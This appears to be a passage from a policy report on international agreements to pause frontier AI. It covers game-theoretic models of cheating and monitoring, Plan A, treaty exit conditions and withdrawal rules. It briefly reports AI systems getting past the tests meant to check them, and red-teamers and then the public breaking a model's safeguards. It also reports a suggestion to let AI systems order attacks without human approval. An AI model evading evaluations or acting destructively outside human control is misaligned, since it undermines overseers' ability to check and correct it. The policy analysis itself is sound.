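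Another obstacle to a full treaty is that the US Senate must approve it by a two-thirds vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48. Some American politicians want strict limits on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Such warnings matter to a treaty because they may change what governments believe about the risk, but Ansari does not speak for Congress.

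### The call by 22 political leaders

In September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" alongside the UN General Assembly. According to the Tribune, their countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders cited cases of AI systems getting past the checks meant to test them, including the attack on Hugging Face.

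The leaders want companies to publish safety protocols, with compulsory testing and outside review. Governments would develop common standards and report serious incidents to one another. The UN would consider creating a body that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI systems crossed agreed levels of capability. This is closer to Trager and colleagues' proposal for certifying countries than to MIRI's ban. The declaration is a political statement, so it does not legally bind even its signatories.

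The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Britain did not sign the declaration. The absence of Japan and South Korea weakens the group's bargaining position, because they supply materials and memory that AI chips need. The European Union has one strong source of leverage, the chipmaking-equipment company ASML. If the signatories and the main chip suppliers acted together, they could make access to equipment conditional on following safety rules. They would risk retaliation from the United States and China, and nothing in the declaration suggests that they intend to try.

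### Objections to binding agreements

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published by the legal website Lawfare, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but accept no formal limits, mainly because it leads and they expect its rivals to use any new limits to catch up or overtake it. In his paper for the R Street Institute, Thierer adds that no major power will restrict itself in advance while its adversaries may be making progress, openly or in secret.

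This argument is strong against a limit that only the United States accepts. It is weaker against a treaty that also binds China from the start and lets American inspectors verify compliance, since China couldn't use the agreement to catch up unless it cheated successfully. The leading country still gives up more, however. If one of the two states in the game has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both race, its average payoff from racing is 48 at a 2 per cent risk, compared with 40 from a perfectly obeyed treaty. It prefers the treaty once the risk from one racer exceeds about 2.5 per cent. McBride and Thierer think people have exaggerated the dangers of AI, and if they are right, their conclusion largely follows.

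McBride and Thierer also say that nations cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is evidence for their view. But the Soviet Union also destroyed 1,846 missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, more than twice as many as the United States, while American inspectors watched. An authoritarian government can keep an agreement that it finds useful and that others can check. McBride and Thierer's stronger objection is that AI research is harder to check than missiles. They doubt that any government would give its rivals the access to models, data and code that inspectors would need.

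As further evidence that China won't join, they cite its refusal to endorse a non-binding plan for responsible military AI at an international conference in 2024. If Bessent has described the Shenzhen meeting accurately, China has since become more willing to accept at least one principle of that kind. Its reluctance to put the principle in writing suggests the change is small.

Another objection is that people disagree about what "safe" or "aligned" AI means. McBride and Thierer point to research in which people within a single country disagreed about how an AI system should behave, and they expect agreement between democracies and dictatorships to be far harder. This is a serious problem for a treaty that requires AI to have particular values. It matters less for a limit on training, because two governments can agree to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP for different reasons. One might fear extinction,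 while the other might fear that its rival will develop advanced AI first.

Thierer accepts that treaties and sanctions can help with some malicious uses of AI, but he prefers soft law, meaning informal rules and professional norms, backed by constant communication between countries, developers and other groups. Soft law is quicker to adopt than a treaty and easier to change, and it doesn't need the votes of 67 senators. Whether it could restrain a race depends on the same beliefs about risk. Suppose that regular talks and shared incident reports raised each state's confidence in the other's restraint from 30 to 50 per cent. That would be enough for both to hold back if they put the risk at 10 per cent, but not if they put it at 2 per cent, because a state would then race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint.

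## How long an agreement could last, and how it would end

Governments with good reason to join a treaty today may lose that reason later. If factories keep making chips during a pause, a country that decides to cheat in the third year has far more compute than it had in the first. Gan uses a game to work out when this would make an agreement collapse. Its players are the leader and follower from his analysis of unilateral pauses, in which the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops.

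### Gan's agreement game

The game has four steps:

1. The leader proposes a pause with a certain amount of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring.
3. Each country either pauses or secretly carries on.
4. If only one carries on, inspectors may find out in time. The other country then resumes its own development or keeps waiting.

In Gan's main example, survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the most powerful AI is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one gets away with cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Development costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs it 0.2. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. By the same method, a successful cheat gets 3.2, each country in a race gets 1.0,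 and a country that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. (Gan chose these values for illustration and has no evidence for them.)

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. Monitoring can change that only if a country thinking of cheating expects the other to respond by resuming development. In the example it should expect this, because the other country gets 1.0 from resuming and 0.6 from waiting. In general, a country will resume if the control it can expect to win back is worth more than the extra development cost and the extra risk to its survival. Here the control is worth 1.2, and the cost and risk total 0.8.

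A country that cheats gets a payoff of 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time and 3.2 if they don't, while a country that complies gets 2.5. Cheating is therefore no longer worthwhile, on average, once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent.

That chance depends on the monitoring, m, and the response window, w. Gan measures m by how many times a month, on average, inspectors would detect a secret programme. The chance of at least one detection within w months is 1 − exp(−m·w), so a 32 per cent chance requires m × w to be 0.383. But monitoring costs each country η for every unit of m, and neither will pay more than it gains by cooperating instead of racing. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies

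ln[(B − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ m ≤ (C − R) / η,

where C is the payoff from cooperation, B from a successful breakout and R from a race. In words, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. Even when the condition holds, the countries may still race, because each prefers to race if it expects the other to.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

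If the follower breaks out, the leader has to respond before the follower overtakes it, so the response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. The main example assumes that restarting is instant and that compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. The longer the follower waits before cheating, therefore, the faster it can catch up, although the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

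With η = 27, each country will pay for at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, detections a month. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
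| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than bear the burden of inspections.

Several changes would move the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
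| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control after a race | 10.8 |
| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout safer. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk under a completed 36-month pause by about a third. In the example, this reduction raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research adds more than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

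At half the monitoring cost, the follower could no longer, from month 31.8, overtake the leader before the pause ends on schedule at month 36 and the leader restarts, so that month isn't really a breaking point.

Rivals of similar strength have less time to respond. At Gan's monitoring cost, a follower that relies entirely on its own research catches up too soon for any agreement to hold. If the two countries are also equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement between them can start only if a lead must reach about seven months or more before a country can exploit it.

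The standard of deterrence is also low. A country that cheated at the point where monitoring only just deters it would have a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it. Even if both countries spent all they were willing to at the start, the chance of catching a breakout in time would be only 49 per cent. A 90 per cent chance would require each country to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Gan's condition may satisfy a government that worries about losing its lead, but it is unlikely to satisfy one that thinks a single breakout could kill everyone.

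### How much depends on the assumptions

The agreement has an expiry date only because compute keeps growing, which Gan assumes will continue. If that growth stopped on the day the pause began, his equation for the follower would give a constant catch-up time of about 15 months. A treaty could stop the growth by closing chip factories or limiting their output. The draft by Scher and colleagues does neither, and lets factories keep making AI chips as long as the chips go to monitored sites. Monitoring should make the chips harder to use in secret, but a government that openly broke the treaty could seize them all.

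Freezing compute would be expensive, and it wouldn't be enough if better methods kept appearing, because a country could save them up and use them all on the day it broke the treaty. A treaty has to restrict both chips and research. Otherwise, other countries would have less and less time to respond to a violation.

Gan also assumes that a breakout succeeds when the follower overtakes the frozen leader. In his simulation, the leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches the top of the capability scale first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. His result applies when even a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

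The results are most sensitive to the risk of catastrophe. Gan replaced the example's risks with those from his simulations, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time and a completed 36-month pause 2.3 per cent. At first no agreement is possible, because the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so the follower can cheat without fear of a response. Six months of safety research reduces the danger of a race enough to make the leader's threat to race believable, and the agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Fear of AI makes a government more willing to hold back, but it can also discourage it from responding to cheating. When Gan assumes only a 28 per cent risk of catastrophe from a race, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

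Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast, and Gan doesn't present it as one. The reason for the deadline is more robust than the date. If compute keeps growing and nothing else changes, a cheat will need less and less time, so inspectors will have to work faster.

### Plan A and its five-year pause

*AI 2040 Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario of what the AI Futures Project thinks governments should do. The plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't believe people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but thinks they can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and AI research is public.

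Five years is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example. But compute grows more slowly in Plan A, according to figures in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought. Compute roughly quintuples each year from 2030 to 2033, then grows by a factor of between 1.3 and 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. Under Gan's equations, with his other numbers unchanged, an agreement can hold for about 42 months if compute doubles every year, 65 months if it grows 1.6-fold and 11 years if it grows 1.3-fold. Plan A would pass the test at the two slower rates and fail at the fastest.

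Plan A's other features make the test harder. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI, whereas Plan A's begins near the top of his scale, where he assumes that AI makes research ten times as fast. Plan A also makes the rivals more alike. Under the plan, new methods are published, and by 2040 the United States' share of the world's compute falls from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent, while China's rises from 8 to 20 per cent.

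Forethought thinks that a secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week. An agreement could hold with a window that short only if monitoring were about 30 times cheaper than in Gan's example. Plan A's openness would reduce the cost, but nobody knows by how much. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and would struggle to use the best legal AI systems undetected. This reply deals well with hidden projects, but it doesn't cover a government that openly takes over its own data centres.

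Plan A relies on a harsher response to open defiance than resuming the race. The United States would build almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would run only while they received regular approval messages from the other country. If one side cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

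Forethought doubts that either side would punish cheating by destroying the other's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. Both countries would then depend on older chips they had kept in storage, and the United States would have ten times as many, so China would end up in a worse position. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, which by then would make up most of the economy.

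Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems order the attack without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone could intervene.

If the deal collapsed, the accumulated compute would make AI progress much faster. Forethought combines two of the AI Futures Project's estimates, that compute grows about ten-thousandfold by 2040 and that each tenfold increase makes AI's self-improvement about five times faster. Together they imply a speedup of roughly 600-fold, enough to fit a year of progress into less than a day. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, agrees that a breakdown of the deal seems a bigger risk than a secret project, and that people have underrated it.

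As an alternative, Forethought would stop the growth of compute and let methods improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this turned out to be a mistake, but would find it very hard to scrap chips they already had. However, new methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Researchers may also find it easier to follow the reasoning of a very large system built with today's methods than of a smaller one built with better methods. Forethought only leans towards its alternative, and the choice depends on whether governments could detect cheating and respond within days.

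Plan A sets a date for restarting, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no procedures for making decisions. The two governments would need such procedures if they disagreed in 2040 about whether restarting was safe.

### Conditions for ending a halt

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight earlier agreements on arms and the environment and found that none specifies what would have to be true for it to end because it had done its job. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied country can leave. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, assumes a treaty that limits training compute and asks what should allow its members to raise the limit. He rates each possible condition by four standards:

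- accuracy, or whether it would be met only once the danger was under control;
- verifiability, or whether all members could tell that it had been met;
- sovereignty, or how much freedom it leaves each country;
- precedent in earlier treaties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limit stays until all agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
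| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members write the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy the most important standard, followed by sovereignty. Progress on safety is the only condition he rates highly for accuracy, but it is difficult to measure. He describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, during which none of them found a way to make it produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed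 its limits too early.

Finke's rating for an absence of incidents looks generous, because good behaviour by the systems a treaty allows is weak evidence about the stronger ones it forbids. He also points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose.

He recommends a compromise in which the limits would apply for five years, while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

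This approach is sensible given what nobody knows yet, but it favours whichever country most wants to resume. That country can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the treaty to expire. If the limits instead continued until members agreed to lift them, the advantage would shift to the most cautious country, which could block progress for ever. Negotiators have to choose between the risk that the limits end too soon and the risk that they last too long.

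### START's fixed term and MIRI's open-ended halt

| | START (1991) | Finke's proposal | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Five years, with a two-year extension | Unlimited |
| Notice before withdrawal | Six months | Four months | 12 months |
| Extra duties for a country that leaves | None | None | Give up or disable large AI clusters and chipmaking equipment |

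START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. A party could withdraw early if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing the treaty, but Russia and three other successor states took over its obligations, and the treaty ran its full term from 1994 to 2009. Its successor, New START, ran for ten years and was extended once for five more. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

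Fixed terms suited these treaties partly because building large numbers of missiles and submarines takes years. A country waiting for an AI treaty to expire could have its data centres and plans ready and start a huge training run the next day.

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence, and governments can always shorten a long halt. They suggest several conditions for lifting the limits:

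- researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in controlling AI;
- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious AI project is under way with the whole world monitoring it.

Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These suggestions are only in the commentary, so under the treaty the United States and China could lift the limits before the conditions were met, or keep them long afterwards.

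*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* rejects a permanent halt because it expects the halt to fall apart eventually, and because a secret project becomes more likely to succeed the longer the halt lasts. Gan's game supports this reasoning if compute keeps growing. It gives less support if the halt also covers chips and research, although public patience could still run out.

### Building up to a halt in stages

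Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept their whole treaty at once, so they describe one way of building up to it:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips and developing ways to verify limits.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs.
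3. They negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test the inspections.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The incident channel and dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resemble parts of the first two stages. The weakness is that the stages have no dates, and none before the fourth limits training. Scher and his co-authors themselves warn against waiting, because chips will spread and somebody may train a system that is dangerous just to run. Adding a provisional training limit to the second stage would reduce this danger but make that stage harder to agree on.

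### If a party leaves early

Notice periods for withdrawal serve opposite purposes in these proposals. Finke's is four months, short enough for a member to react if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up. He chose that length because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken four months. Scher and colleagues want a year so that inspectors can make sure the departing country will be unable to build superintelligence.

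A notice period may achieve little, as North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed. In 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires, then suspended its withdrawal with one day to go. When it left in January 2003, it claimed that only that one day of notice remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions but did not stop the programme.

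Under MIRI's draft, a country that left would have to hand over or disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. This might work against a small country, but a government that leaves because it believes its supreme interests are in danger is unlikely to surrender its most valuable technology, and nobody could force the United States or China to do so. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but those would have to be in place before anyone wanted to leave.

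A halt may be worthwhile even if it later collapses. In Gan's simulations, the risk of catastrophe falls from 80 to 27 per cent if both countries pause for 12 months, do safety research and then resume, and to 7 per cent if the pause lasts 24 months. But if both programmes run to the end, the risk is 79 per cent after a 24-month pause, compared with 99 per cent in a race.

Forethought's warning about stored-up compute suggests the opposite. Gan's model is poorly suited to assessing that warning, because in the model a faster race does harm only by leaving less time for safety research. If people also need time to notice and correct mistakes, a race that begins after years of chip production could be more dangerous than one that begins today. Limiting chip production during the halt would reduce that danger, whether or not the treaty ended on schedule.
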